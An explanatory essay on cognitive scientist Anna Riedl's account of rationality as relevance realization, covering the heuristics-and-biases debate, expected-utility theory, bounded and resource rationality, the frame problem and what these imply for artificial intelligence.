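# Anna Riedl on human rationality and what it implies for AI and AI safety

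## Riedl's work and the dispute over human rationality

Anna Riedl is a cognitive scientist from Vienna who studies how people and other agents judge and decide when nobody can calculate the odds. The subject draws on psychology, economics, philosophy and artificial intelligence. Her central claim is that the hard part of rationality is working out what matters in a situation, which comes before any calculation of the best option. The claim grew out of a dispute among psychologists, now about fifty years old, over whether people are rational and what "rational" should mean.

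Riedl studied in a joint master's programme in Vienna and Bratislava. She told the University of Vienna that she drew a historical map of cognitive science while in Bratislava because she still did not feel she understood what the field was. She has also worked for non-profit organisations, teaching what the World Economic Forum's short profile *Anna Riedl* describes as a quantitative and strategic approach to impact.

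In a 2021 podcast interview, Clearer Thinking's *Rationality and Cognitive Science*, Riedl and the host, Spencer Greenberg, discuss the dispute over human rationality. The fullest statement of her views is her Vienna master's thesis, *Rationality as Relevance Realization* (2022), which the biologist and philosopher Johannes Jaeger supervised. She wrote its later sections with John Vervaeke, a cognitive scientist at the University of Toronto, and puts her share of those at 80 percent. The two also posted a preprint of the argument, *Rationality and Relevance Realization* (2022). In 2023 she gave it as a talk at Rationality Vienna, a local meetup, and at an event called Fluidity Forum. Both recordings are on her newsletter, in annaleptikon's *Rationality and Relevance Realization*. *Naturalizing relevance realization*, a paper by Jaeger, Riedl and three colleagues published in *Frontiers in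 Psychology* in June 2024, argues that agency and cognition are fundamentally not computational. That September, Balázs Kégl interviewed her about the paper and about AI in *Anna Riedl*, an episode of the podcast *I, scientist*.

### Rationality as consistency

Riedl divides rationality into epistemic rationality, which concerns how well an agent's beliefs match the world, and instrumental rationality, which concerns how well the agent reaches its goals, whatever they are, with the means it has. A hiker who wants to reach a hut before dark needs both, because choosing a good path depends on a correct belief about the distance.

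Economists and decision theorists have a precise account of the instrumental part. Suppose a gamble $P$ yields outcome $x_i$ with probability $p_i$, and the number $u(x_i)$ measures how much the agent values that outcome. The expected utility of the gamble is then

$$V(P) = \sum_i p_i \, u(x_i)$$

For someone who values every euro equally, a fair coin toss that loses 10 euros or wins 20 has an expected utility of ½ × (−10) + ½ × 20 = 5. If the chance of losing rises to two thirds, the expected utility drops to 0.

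In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that an agent whose preferences obey a few axioms always chooses according to this formula. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* gives a standard version of the axioms. The agent must be able to compare any two gambles. Its preferences must also be transitive, so someone who prefers coffee to tea and tea to water must prefer coffee to water. If that person preferred water to coffee, no three numbers could represent the ranking, because the number for coffee would have to be both higher and lower than the number for water. The continuity axiom requires that, for any outcome ranked between two others, some gamble between those two is exactly as good. The independence axiom requires that mixing the same third gamble into two others never reverses the preference between them.

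An example shows how the axioms produce the formula. An agent can win a week at the sea, a day's hike or nothing, where the sea has a utility of 1 and nothing has a utility of 0. By continuity, the agent finds some chance of the sea exactly as good as a guaranteed hike. If that chance is 40 percent, the hike has a utility of 0.4. By independence, a ticket with a half chance of the sea and a half chance of the hike is as good as one that replaces the hike with a 40 percent chance of the sea. The ticket is therefore worth a 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7 chance of the sea, which is also its expected utility. An agent who likes the sea best and chooses consistently will take the ticket with the highest expected utility, even without calculating it. This is why economists say that people who obey the axioms behave "as if" they maximize utility.

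The result does not limit what the agent can want. A keener hiker might give up the hike only for a 90 percent chance of the sea. The hike then has a utility of 0.9 and the ticket 0.95, and this person is as rational as the first. A miser and a philanthropist can both satisfy every axiom. Greenberg makes the same point in the interview when he warns that "utility" here does not mean happiness or well-being.

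Riedl told Greenberg that nobody can check directly whether a person maximizes utility, because that would take too much knowledge of the person's goals and constraints. Psychologists can check for violations of the axioms much more easily, and Riedl describes how researchers count these violations as an inverse measure of rationality. The count can be misleading, because many reported violations of transitivity compare choices that people made at different moments, and they may have changed their minds in between, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out.

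### The Great Rationality Debate

Until about 1970 most psychologists thought people did fairly well by such standards. A 1967 review of 110 articles found that the laws of statistics were a good first approximation of how people draw inferences. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky overturned that view. They argued that people judge uncertain matters by heuristics, simple rules that usually work but sometimes fail in predictable ways. For example, someone who uses the availability heuristic judges an event likely when examples come easily to mind, and so overestimates the likelihood of memorable dangers. Kahneman and Tversky kept logic, probability theory and the axioms as the standard and measured how far people departed from it. Their approach is the axiomatic side of what psychologists call the Great Rationality Debate.

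Gerd Gigerenzer leads the other side, which studies ecological rationality, or how well a strategy fits the environment in which someone uses it. One of his school's favourite examples is a baseball player running to catch a high ball. Experiments suggest that the player fixes his gaze on the ball and adjusts his running speed to keep the angle of gaze constant. This brings him to the right spot without his having to calculate the ball's path or estimate wind, spin or distance. The rule ignores most of the available information and is useless for most other tasks, but neither is a fault when the task is to catch a ball.

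Riedl relates the two schools to two labels from the psychologist Keith Stanovich. Meliorists believe that people fall far short of the rational ideal and that training or better-designed choices can narrow the gap. Panglossians, named after Voltaire's optimist Dr Pangloss, believe that human reasoning is already about as good as it can be. Axiomatic researchers tend to be Meliorists and ecological ones Panglossians, but Riedl told Greenberg that the match is imperfect. Greenberg doubted that anyone could fully defend the Panglossian view. He said that people stick with failing projects because of what they have already spent, even when they have months to think it over. Riedl answered that past investment can change what it makes sense to do next, and that someone years into a project often cannot know how it will turn out. She did not claim that the behaviour is always sensible, and she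 called herself agnostic on whether people are rational in general.

Gigerenzer (2024) says openly in *The rationality wars* that he writes as a contestant in the dispute. Part of his case is that the experimental method changed. In a 1966 experiment by Tversky and his doctoral supervisor, Ward Edwards, each of 24 participants had 1,000 trials to learn how a random device behaved. The later studies with Kahneman mostly used short written puzzles that took a few minutes and gave no chance to learn. Gigerenzer also asks whether breaking the axioms harms people. In theory, a person with circular preferences will pay for one trade after another and end up back at the start, poorer. He and two colleagues found over 100 studies that reported intransitive choices, but no evidence in them that anyone had lost money this way. This is a gap in the Meliorist case, although such a search can only find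 losses that somebody tried to measure.

Scholars disagree about what divides the two sides. The philosophers Richard Samuels, Stephen Stich and Michael Bishop argued in *Ending the Rationality Wars* (2002) that there is little real disagreement between them. Kahneman and Tversky thought the dispute was about terminology. Gigerenzer rejects both readings and holds that the dispute is about which standard of good reasoning is right. Riedl said in 2021 that she was trying to unify the schools, which in her view abstract differently from the same phenomenon and "are really not disagreeing about facts in the world." By 2022 she had concluded in her thesis that full unification fails, though each side gains from the attempt.

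Riedl's account of the disagreement is too generous in one respect, because some of the dispute is plainly factual. She writes that readers can set aside worries about the heuristics-and-biases findings because of a large replication published in 2020. Later in the thesis, she describes that study as a replication of prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's model of choice under risk, so it does not confirm the whole programme. Gigerenzer also reports that his group found no availability bias when it repeated a famous 1973 experiment.

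### A screening test, in percentages and in people

Greenberg gave Riedl a standard example. A doctor screens a random member of the public for a cancer that affects 1 person in 10 million. The test is 99 percent accurate for both sick and healthy people, and it comes back positive. Many people conclude that the patient almost certainly has the cancer.

Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives a very different answer:

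$$\frac{0.99 \times 0.0000001}{0.99 \times 0.0000001 + 0.01 \times 0.9999999} \approx 0.00001$$

The chance is about 1 in 100,000. Few readers could see that from the percentages, but it becomes obvious once they imagine screening all 10 million people and count people instead.

| | Has the cancer | Does not have it |
|---|---|---|
| Test positive | 1 | about 100,000 |
| Test negative | 0 | about 9,900,000 |

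The one sick person almost certainly tests positive, but so do 1 percent of the healthy people, or about 100,000. The patient in the surgery could be any of them.

Kahneman and Tversky's best-known puzzle of this type works the same way. In a city where 85 percent of cabs are green and 15 percent are blue, a witness who is right 80 percent of the time says that the cab in a night-time accident was blue. Most people put the chance that it was blue at 80 percent. But out of 100 cabs, the witness would call 12 of the 15 blue ones and 17 of the 85 green ones blue, so the chance is 12 in 29, or about 41 percent. Some philosophers and psychologists dispute even this answer, because the story leaves open how a witness's reliability in a test carries over to a real accident.

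Gigerenzer's school has shown that the wording of a puzzle strongly affects how people answer it. In another puzzle, most people rate it more probable that a woman called Linda is a bank teller and a feminist than that she is a bank teller, which cannot be true. When researchers asked instead how many of 100 women like Linda fit each description, the error largely disappeared. Greenberg concluded that people who make a mistake in the laboratory may not make it in everyday life, and Riedl agreed that people are less biased than the early studies suggested.

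These results support the ecological school's view of how well people reason. They are much weaker evidence against the axiomatic standard, because counting patients and applying Bayes' rule give the same answer. The screening puzzle states every possibility and every number in advance, and hardly anyone doubts that probability theory is the right guide in such cases. The deeper objection to the standard concerns situations where nobody can list all the possibilities and their probabilities.

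### Small worlds and large worlds

In 1921 the economist Frank Knight separated risk, where the probabilities are known or knowable, from uncertainty, where they are not. Roulette involves risk. John Maynard Keynes gave the price of copper in twenty years as an example of uncertainty. Milton Friedman later dismissed the distinction, arguing that economists can treat people as if they assigned a probability to every conceivable event.

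Riedl and Gigerenzer reply to Friedman in terms taken from the statistician Leonard Savage. In 1954 Savage extended expected-utility theory to agents who supply their own probabilities, but he meant the theory for what he called small worlds, in which the agent can list every possible state of affairs, action and consequence in advance. He thought it ridiculous to apply it beyond them. A slot machine with a hidden bias is still a small world, since the player knows all the possible results and lacks only the odds. Starting a company or planning a war takes place in a large world, where no one can list in advance all the outcomes that will matter. By Gigerenzer's account, Savage thought it just as ridiculous to apply the theory to intractable problems such as chess, where the rules leave nothing unforeseen but no computer can work out the best line of play.

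Friedman's remedy does not cover this case. A planner can add an entry for "something I have not thought of" and guess that it has a 5 percent chance. But the formula also requires a utility for that entry, and the planner has no basis for assigning one without knowing what the entry contains. Riedl, like many on the ecological side, calls this condition radical uncertainty.

Savage accepted that people have to select small worlds from the large one before they can calculate anything, but he admitted, "I am unable to formulate criteria for selecting these small worlds." Riedl quotes this passage in the thesis and builds on it. She places the core of rationality in the step from the large world to a small one, which she calls relevance realization, after Vervaeke. Other writers instead sort problems into small worlds and large ones, each with its own methods.

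### The aim of artificial intelligence

The dispute bears on AI because AI researchers borrowed their goal from the same theory. In her thesis, Riedl quotes the field's standard textbook, in which Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig define a rational agent as one that selects the action it expects to do best on its performance measure, given what it has perceived and whatever knowledge its builders gave it. Russell and Norvig add that "computational rationality" would have been a more precise name for the field than "artificial intelligence". Late in the thesis and again on annaleptikon, Riedl makes the stronger claim that the field was originally going to have that name. If AI researchers aim to build rational agents, people who disagree about what rationality is also disagree about what those researchers are trying to build.

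Hahn (2026) observes in the survey *Human Rationality in Research* that researchers can test whether an AI system contradicts itself and whether the options it proposes maximize expected utility, much as they test people. Such a test presents the system with a problem that someone has already reduced to a small world. A system could pass every time and still choose with perfect consistency among the wrong options when left to itself in a large world.

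## Limits of the ideal expected-utility agent

In the fifth chapter of her thesis, Riedl starts with an agent that always maximizes expected utility and then makes its situation more realistic. The agent has to think in real time, it has limited data, it does not know which methods suit its surroundings, and other people choose how its options are worded. Riedl does not reject expected utility, but she argues that the formula determines less with each change. Her argument is much stronger for some changes than for others.

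### Thinking takes time

Riedl opens with an example from the cognitive scientist Samuel Gershman and his colleagues. A driver on the way to give a presentation sees a traffic jam ahead and has a few seconds to decide whether to take the last exit for several miles. The best choice is the route most likely to get the driver there on time, but working out which route that is would take longer than the driver has. The driver also has to decide how much thought the question deserves.

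In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), Russell and Subramanian distinguished four things "rational" could mean for such an agent, three of which can be illustrated with a chess program. A perfectly rational program would make the move with the highest expected utility at every instant, given what it knows. No such program exists, because computing a move takes time. A calculatively rational program would eventually return the move that was right when it began to think, but it might take 10⁵⁰ times too long. (Riedl's thesis gives this figure as ten times, which greatly understates the problem.) A program with metalevel rationality would run whichever calculations lead to the best move within the time limit, but choosing those calculations also takes calculation, and is often harder than choosing the move.

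Russell and Subramanian therefore proposed bounded optimality. They stopped looking for the best move or the best train of thought and looked for the best program that a given machine can run:

$$l^* = \arg\max_{l \in L_M} V(l, M, E)$$

Here $L_M$ is the set of programs that machine $M$ can run, $E$ is the environment, and $V$ is the machine's expected utility in that environment when it runs program $l$. A real machine can meet this standard because the comparison includes only programs it can run. Russell and Subramanian constructed programs that meet it for a simple class of machines, which they illustrated with an automated mail sorter.

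In *Resource-rational analysis*, Lieder and Griffiths (2020) apply the same idea to people. They call a mental strategy resource-rational if it makes the best use of a person's limited time and mental capacity.

A defender of the axioms can accept all of this. A bounded-optimal program is still the one with the highest expected utility, and the axioms don't require anyone to calculate. A standard can also be useful even if nobody can meet it. Riedl describes this step as lowering the ceiling. Her more ambitious claim, which depends on evidence, is that many supposed biases are the best that a mind with limited time can do.

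Her main evidence concerns anchoring, the tendency of estimates to stay close to a starting number. In one experiment, Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune and asked people whether the number of African countries in the United Nations was above or below the result. People then estimated the number, and their answers leaned towards the one on the wheel.

A small calculation shows how this could be efficient. Suppose someone's first guess at a bus's delay is 16 minutes off, and each round of thought halves the error. They lose 1.5 points for each round and 1 point for each minute of error. They would lose 16 points by answering at once, 9.5 after one round, 7 after two, 6.5 after three and 7 again after four. The best plan is to stop after three rounds, with the answer still 2 minutes off in the direction of the first guess. If they lose 2 points for each minute of error, a fourth round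 is worthwhile, and the error falls to 1 minute. An efficient thinker should therefore adjust further when the penalty for errors is larger.

Lieder, Griffiths and Huys (2018) tested this prediction in *Empirical evidence for resource-rational anchoring and adjustment*. Participants saw when a bus had left on ten earlier days and then predicted when a passenger would depart. In some rounds they lost 30 points for each second of thought, and in some rounds they lost 10 points for each unit of error. In the first experiment, 24 people started from their own guesses. In the second, 43 people first had to say whether the passenger would leave before or after a stated time, which served as the anchor. The table shows how far people moved from the starting point toward the true time, as a share of the total distance.

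| | Own starting guess | Anchor supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Time free, errors free | 43.6% | 30.0% |
| Time free, errors costly | 57.8% | 44.4% |
| Time costly, errors free | 19.6% | 24.5% |
| Time costly, errors costly | 42.5% | 32.0% |

People adjusted further when the penalty for errors was higher, and less when the penalty for taking time was higher. They could not have adjusted all the way, because the experimenters drew the departure times at random from a realistic distribution. The differences between the rows are therefore more informative than the amounts of adjustment themselves. Those differences are in the direction Lieder and colleagues predicted, but they don't show that people stop at the best point. Because the experiments used only two penalty levels, they also left open whether people vary their adjustment by degrees or switch between a fast and a slow mode.

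*Cognitive Biases* (2023), by Enke, Gneezy and colleagues, tested whether large rewards reduce errors in reasoning. In the study, 1,236 students in Nairobi worked on standard puzzles, such as estimating a quantity after seeing an arbitrary number. Some could earn a bonus of about 130 dollars, more than a typical participant's monthly income, and others could earn 1.30 dollars. Students offered the large bonus thought for about 40 percent longer, but the bonus did not significantly reduce anchoring on the arbitrary number or neglect of base rates. Scores improved significantly only on the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions have an intuitive but wrong answer.

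The two anchoring results are compatible, because more thought does not help much if someone lacks the facts. One of the Nairobi questions was how many minutes light takes to travel from the Sun to Jupiter, whereas Lieder and colleagues had taught their participants what they needed to know. The base-rate puzzles are harder to explain this way, because they contained all the necessary information and most students still got them wrong. Resource rationality is hard to test if its defenders can add a new limit after every failure, for example by saying that these students had reached the limit of their mental capacity. Enke and colleagues suspect that finding the right way to look at a problem matters at least as much as effort, which is close to Riedl's own view.

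Greenberg's sunk-cost objection in the Clearer Thinking interview concerns the same weakness, because people who have months to reconsider a failing project are not short of time. Riedl replied that past investment can change the best next step, which is correct in many cases. Someone four years into a five-year degree has one year left to pay for, while a new student has five. But an expected-utility maximizer would count that difference too. The fallacy is letting past money or effort affect a decision when it makes no difference to the options ahead, as when someone sits through a dull film because the ticket was expensive. Riedl's reply shows that observers may see the fallacy too often, but it does not explain the clear cases. She also agreed with Greenberg that people could often have served their own values better with the information they had.

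### When more analysis makes things worse

Resource rationality takes it for granted that an agent with more time would decide better. Riedl thinks this is often false in uncertain environments, for a reason that comes from statistics. When a method learns from a sample of data, its average squared error has three parts:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance} + \text{noise}$$

Bias is the distance between the truth and the method's average prediction over many possible samples. Variance measures how much the prediction changes from one sample to the next. Noise is the randomness in the outcome that no method can predict.

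Suppose a parcel weighs 10 kilos. One clerk writes down 8 kilos for every parcel, so this clerk's bias is 2, the variance is 0 and the squared error is 4. Another clerk averages several readings from a scale that is right on average but has a variance of 18. With two readings, the second clerk's expected squared error is 9, which is worse than the first clerk's. The second clerk needs at least five readings to do better, and five bring the error down to 3.6.

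Riedl gives a real case from criminology. Investigators can guess where a serial offender lives by taking the midpoint of the crime scenes, or use a more elaborate model that assigns a probability to every patch of the map. In an example with 15 crimes, the model's estimate was almost exactly right, while the midpoint was about 1.5 kilometres off. But across many cases, the midpoint was more accurate when there were fewer than nine crimes.

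Her other example is investing. In 1952 Harry Markowitz worked out how to divide money among assets to get the best return for a given risk. His method needs estimates of each asset's average return and of how the assets move together. A much simpler rule is to put an equal share into each asset. In *Optimal versus naive diversification* (2009), DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal compared equal shares with 14 optimizing models on seven sets of market data. (The thesis text reads "145" models, apparently because the mark for footnote 5 ran into the 14.) None of the models consistently beat equal shares on return relative to risk, the guaranteed return an investor would accept instead, or the amount of trading. To beat equal shares, the optimizing strategies would need about 3,000 months (250 years) of data for 25 assets and about 6,000 months for 50. Investors normally use five or ten years of data.

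The working paper *1/N* (DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal, 2006) shows how Markowitz's method can fail. In its example, two assets each return 8 percent a year on average, carry the same risk, and move almost exactly together, so the right division is half and half. If an investor misjudges one of the returns as 9 percent, the method recommends putting 635 percent of the money into that asset and financing it by betting 535 percent against the other. Equal shares require no estimates, so a small estimation error cannot distort the decision in this way.

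Critics reply that the comparison was unfair to optimization. Collins recounts in *The 1/N portfolio versus the optimal strategy* that Mark Kritzman and two colleagues blamed the practice of treating the last five or ten years as a forecast. In February 2009 this would have meant expecting American shares to lose 5.66 percent a year while bonds gained about 3 percent, and no sensible investor with those expectations would have held shares. Kritzman and his colleagues found that optimizing did better when it used longer samples or even plausible guesses. Other researchers have since argued that many such results come from trying methods until one fits the historical data.

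Gelmini and Uberti (2024), in *The equally weighted portfolio still remains a challenging benchmark*, repeated the comparison with data up to 2023. Again, no strategy consistently beat equal shares, though more strategies beat them on particular datasets than in the original study. For one group of 24 assets, several optimizing models earned more than twice as much per unit of risk as equal shares, but two of these models did worse on the guaranteed-return measure. The evidence therefore doesn't favor either approach overall, and Riedl went a little beyond it when she told Greenberg that simpler strategies often outperform complex ones on average.

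This evidence also does not directly show that more thinking can make decisions worse. The formula concerns how much a method estimates from a given amount of data. Someone could think for a long time, conclude that the data are too limited, and therefore divide the money equally. More data would also reduce the variance without adding bias. Even the simple rule requires judgment. Collins notes that an investor with two bonds and three shares could count five assets or two asset classes, and would end up with different portfolios.

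### No method is best everywhere

If the best method depends on the situation, an agent might still hope for a more general method that does best in all of them. Riedl rules this out with the no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert published in the 1990s, partly with William Macready. Their theorem for search starts with a finite set of candidate solutions and a finite set of possible scores. A problem is a function $f$ that gives every candidate a score. An algorithm tests one candidate after another without repeating any, and $d$ is the list of scores it has found after $m$ tests. For any two algorithms $a_1$ and $a_2$, and any list $d$,

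$$\sum_f P(d \mid f, m, a_1) = \sum_f P(d \mid f, m, a_2)$$

where the sum covers every possible function $f$. If all problems count equally, both algorithms have the same chance of producing any given list of scores. No measure of performance that depends only on those scores can then favour one of them on average, and blind guessing does as well as the cleverest search.

Prediction works in a similar way. Four days can be wet or dry in 16 different sequences. A forecaster who always expects the fourth day to be like the third is right in 8 of them, and one who always expects the opposite is right in the other 8.

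One objection is that this average includes every conceivable problem, and most of those have no pattern, while real weather does. If each day has a 70 percent chance of being like the day before, the forecaster who expects no change is right 70 percent of the time, and the one who expects a change is right 30 percent of the time. Riedl comes close to this point when she writes that good approximations exploit the structure of real-world problems.

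The theorems also don't favor simple rules, which do no better than other rules when all problems count equally. The bias-variance trade-off does not originate in the theorems, contrary to what Riedl writes, because its formula for error holds even for a single problem.

Riedl is right that a method works only if its assumptions fit the environment, but she goes too far in concluding that there can be no general learning algorithm. The theorems do not rule out a single method that does well in every environment people or machines actually meet. Her argument is stronger when she relies on large worlds, where an agent may not know in advance what structure it can exploit.

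### Six hundred lives

In 1981 Tversky and Kahneman asked people to imagine an outbreak that would kill 600 Americans if nobody acted. One group chose between saving 200 people for certain and a gamble with a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Of these, 72 percent chose the sure option. Another group chose between 400 certain deaths and a gamble with a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Of these, 78 percent chose the gamble.

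The two groups faced the same options in different words, and every option leaves 200 survivors on average. The axioms allow a cautious person to choose the sure option and a bold one to gamble, but they do not allow anyone to switch because of the wording. The sure option attracted 72 percent of one group and 22 percent of the other, so if the groups were otherwise alike, at least half of the participants would have switched had they read the other version. Researchers have replicated this framing effect many times.

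Riedl does not dispute the finding. On the axiomatic view, a rational person ignores unnecessary context, but she asks how anyone knows which context is unnecessary. In her version, a colleague presents the programmes to the director of a political mission in one of the two wordings. With enough time, the director can translate the options into neutral terms and compare the numbers. But the colleague chose those words, perhaps because of long experience with such outbreaks, or perhaps to push the director towards one programme. Riedl recalls that credit card lobbyists insisted that shops call any price difference a cash discount rather than a card surcharge.

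Whether to ignore the frame depends on what the speaker knows and wants. The director should ignore it if the numbers are complete or if the speaker is trying to manipulate the choice. A manipulative speaker's wording is still evidence about the speaker, but it should not change the director's view of the programme. But the director should not ignore the frame when the numbers are incomplete and an honest speaker knows more. An expert who keeps talking about the 200 survivors may mean that those 200 are safe and that others might still be saved. A director who reduced this to "200 live, 400 die" would lose that information.

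A defender of the axioms can accept this too. If the director learns something new from the wording, the two presentations no longer describe the same problem, and choosing differently violates no axiom. The director can treat the words as evidence and use Bayes' rule. The boardroom case therefore does not refute the rule against framing effects. But someone still has to judge whether two descriptions present the same problem before applying that rule, and Riedl is interested in this judgment. Her example also does little to excuse the people in the original experiment, who had no colleague to interpret and were instructed to treat the figures as exact.

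Riedl takes a simpler case from the economists John Kay and Mervyn King. Most people who read "A BIRD IN THE THE HAND" inside a triangle miss the second "the". That would be an error at an optician's, where the task is to read exactly what is there, but an actor given the line at an audition should skip the extra word as a misprint.

### Why the two schools stay apart

In the introduction to her thesis, Riedl presents the axiomatic and ecological schools as parts of one framework, but by the fifth chapter she writes that "no unification is possible". She explains why with an image from Herbert Simon, the economist and AI pioneer who introduced the idea of bounded rationality. Simon compared rational behaviour to a pair of scissors, with the mind's computing power as one blade and the structure of the environment as the other.

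Researchers who add the time and effort of thinking to the axiomatic theory can describe the mind's limits precisely, but they assume that the right answer for the environment is already given. Ecological researchers study which strategies suit which environments, but an agent does not know in advance which kind it is in. Riedl concludes that neither approach can incorporate the other, and that a thinking agent has to keep balancing its mental limits with how well its strategies suit the environment.

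Riedl keeps the axioms and probability theory as tools that people have developed and pass on through culture. These tools can correct mistaken beliefs, such as the belief that a small sample will closely resemble the whole population. She also keeps some of the axiomatic school's practical advice, such as deliberately looking for several explanations of the same facts, which can lead someone to a better description of the problem. The formal methods are most useful once someone has found a small world. A doctor can apply Bayes' rule to a positive cancer test because someone has already decided which disease to look for and which test to use.

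## Relevance, and whether a machine can judge it

Before anyone can calculate the best option, someone has to decide which facts the calculation should include. In 1969 John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described an early version of this difficulty in AI, which they called the frame problem. A program that reasons in formal logic has to account for what stays the same when something changes. If a robot moves a cup, the program has to infer that the cup is somewhere else, but also that the door is still shut and the table still has four legs. Writing a separate rule for everything each action leaves unchanged soon becomes unmanageable.

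Logicians made progress on this narrow problem. *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems* (2025) credits Murray Shanahan with applying formal solutions from mathematical logic. Riedl uses the broader meaning that the philosopher Daniel Dennett gave the problem. He asked how an agent can pick out what matters without first checking everything that doesn't.

### The bomb on the wagon

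Riedl's thesis retells Dennett's story about a battery-powered robot. The robot finds a battery on a wagon, so it pulls the wagon without considering what this will do to the bomb that is also on it. Its designers rebuild it to consider side effects as well as intended effects. The new robot stands still because it is working through every side effect it can derive. The designers then notice that only a few side effects matter and tell the robot to list those, but it stands still again.

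The list doesn't help because the robot has to examine a fact before it can mark it as irrelevant. If it knows a million facts, sorting them takes a million checks. The designers could supply a list of irrelevant facts, but it would only be right for the situations they had foreseen. For example, a list that included the colour of a lamp on the wagon would be wrong if the lamp turned out to be part of the bomb.

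People rarely get stuck like this. Riedl writes in her post on annaleptikon that people bring one aspect of the world to the foreground "while intelligently ignoring everything else."

### A board with two missing corners

Sometimes all the facts are in plain view, and the hard part is noticing the relevant one. Suppose someone cuts two diagonally opposite corners off a chessboard, which leaves 62 squares. Can 31 dominoes cover the board if each domino covers two neighbouring squares? The numbers match, so one might start by trying arrangements. But there are almost 13 million ways to cover a full board, and a few hundred failed attempts on the smaller one wouldn't show that covering it is impossible.

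The solution depends on the colours of the squares. Neighbouring squares always differ in colour, so each domino covers one black square and one white one, and 31 dominoes cover 31 of each. But opposite corners have the same colour, so removing them leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other, and no arrangement can work. On a plain grid, the solver would first have to think of colouring the squares.

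On his show, The Cognitive Science Show, Vervaeke explains insight as the moment when people discover they have been attending to the wrong thing. The chessboard is still a small world, since its rules leave nothing out. Most everyday tasks are less clearly defined. Riedl gives the example of taking notes in a lecture, where nobody has specified the starting point, the goal or the permitted steps.

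### A process instead of a property

Relevant facts share no feature by which an agent could recognize them. Vervaeke's example is the sentence "it's windy today", which matters a great deal to someone going sailing and hardly at all to someone staying in, though its meaning and grammar are the same for both. Riedl follows him in comparing relevance with biological fitness. Thick fur helps an animal in the Arctic and harms it in a desert, and no trait makes every organism fit. Biologists can still explain how organisms become fit by describing a process, natural selection, without listing good traits. Vervaeke and Riedl want a theory of the same kind for relevance.

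Relevance depends on the agent as well as its surroundings. Jaeger and colleagues compare a porpoise with a paramecium, a single-celled organism. Both live in water, but the paramecium is so small that water is like thick syrup to it, and it has to drill its way through. The porpoise hardly notices the thickness and needs a streamlined body instead.

A decision theorist could object that relevance does have a general definition. A fact is relevant to the extent that learning it would improve the decision:

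$$\text{value of learning } F = \sum_f p(f)\,\max_a U(a \mid f) \;-\; \max_a U(a)$$

Here $f$ stands for each thing the agent might learn about $F$, and $U(a)$ is the expected utility of action $a$. Suppose getting the battery has a utility of 10 for the robot, an explosion has a utility of −100, and there is a 20 percent chance of a bomb. Pulling the wagon without looking has an expected utility of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −12, so the robot should leave it alone and get 0. If it looks first, it can pull the wagon only when there is no bomb, which has an expected utility of 0.8 × 10 = 8. Learning whether there is a bomb therefore has a value of 8 − 0 = 8. Learning the colour of the walls has no value, because no colour would change what the robot does.

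This is a good definition, but it does not help the robot act. The robot can apply it only to facts and outcomes it has already thought of, and doing the calculation for a million facts would take even longer than sorting them. Riedl's claim is convincing if it is about how an agent finds what is relevant, but much less convincing if it means that nobody can define relevance.

Vervaeke proposes that what strikes a person as relevant results from competing pressures, and that the brain never calculates relevance. One pressure is toward efficiency, which favours whatever has worked before with the least effort. The other is toward resilience, which favours keeping alternatives in reserve in case things change. For example, people look where they expect to find something useful, but once they have inspected a spot, their attention is slower to return to it, which pushes them to look elsewhere.

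The right balance between trying new options and sticking with familiar ones depends on the situation. Suppose a commuter knows a route that takes 30 minutes and hears of another that is equally likely to take 20 or 40. On a single trip, trying the new route saves no time on average. Over 100 trips, trying it once and then keeping the faster route saves 495 minutes on average. The commuter would miss that saving by never trying the new route, and would lose some of it by continuing to experiment afterwards. Vervaeke thinks the brain keeps producing variations and selecting among them, much as evolution does.

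This account does not exclude machines. Programs that learn from rewards have to balance exploring with using what they already know, and computer scientists have studied that trade-off for decades. Jaeger and colleagues accept that Vervaeke's account is still computational, but they object that it takes the agent's goals for granted. They look to biology for the origin of those goals.

Riedl has also corrected herself on how relevance relates to truth. In her Fluidity Forum talk, she said that after realizing how important relevance is, she could hardly empathize with people who put truth first. In the post that accompanies the recording, she calls this false. She writes that understanding the world is crucial to reaching one's goals, and that looking for the truth usually helps one find what is relevant. She still considers relevance more important for deciding what to do, because many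 truths have no bearing on action. Dennett's robot must both have a true belief about the bomb and think of the bomb before it pulls.

### The case against algorithms

In the 2024 paper, Jaeger, Riedl and their co-authors go further and argue that every organism, even a bacterium, can judge what is relevant, and that no algorithm can fully do so. Their argument has four premises. Algorithms work inside a small world that someone has defined in advance. Judging relevance requires goals of one's own. Only living things, which have to keep rebuilding themselves, have such goals. An organism's goals, actions and opportunities shape one another in a way that no algorithm fully captures.

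**Algorithms work inside a predefined small world.** Jaeger and colleagues define an algorithm as a finite set of instructions that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can carry out. They argue that if programmers give an algorithm several ways of framing a problem and rules for choosing between them, these add up to one larger frame. The algorithm can't search for the best frame either, because that search would need a frame of its own, and so on without end.

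Jaeger and colleagues are right that a computer's basic operations are fixed, but that doesn't mean the range of problems it can handle is fixed too. English has only 26 letters, yet people can write English books on subjects nobody listed in advance. An agent can also avoid the endless search by starting with habits it never chose. Jaeger and colleagues say this about bacteria, which inherit their responses to sugar and toxins from ancestors that survived. Training could give a machine its first habits in a similar way.

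Software can also revise what it treats as relevant. *Realize What Matters* (Theologitis, Light and colleagues, 2026) uses Vervaeke's theory to design R3Con, a system that answers questions about large collections of documents. In one example, it had to find everyone Dracula kills on his voyage to England and during his stay there, using the letters, diaries and newspaper reports that make up Bram Stoker's novel. A newspaper report of an unidentified corpse tied to the helm of a ship seems unimportant until one reads in the ship's log that the captain planned to tie his hands to the wheel.

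R3Con has a language model summarize what each document contributes to the question. The model then rereads each document alongside the first summaries of all the others, but without its own first summary of that document, and writes a new one. Next it decides how to organize the material, fills in the details and works out an answer. R3Con found all 13 victims, while nine rival systems failed on the ship's crew. It also beat the best rival by about 20 percentage points on one benchmark and 8 on another. Nobody told R3Con in advance which details would matter or how to arrange them. But Theologitis and colleagues supplied the question and the documents, so the result does not show that software can decide what is worth asking.

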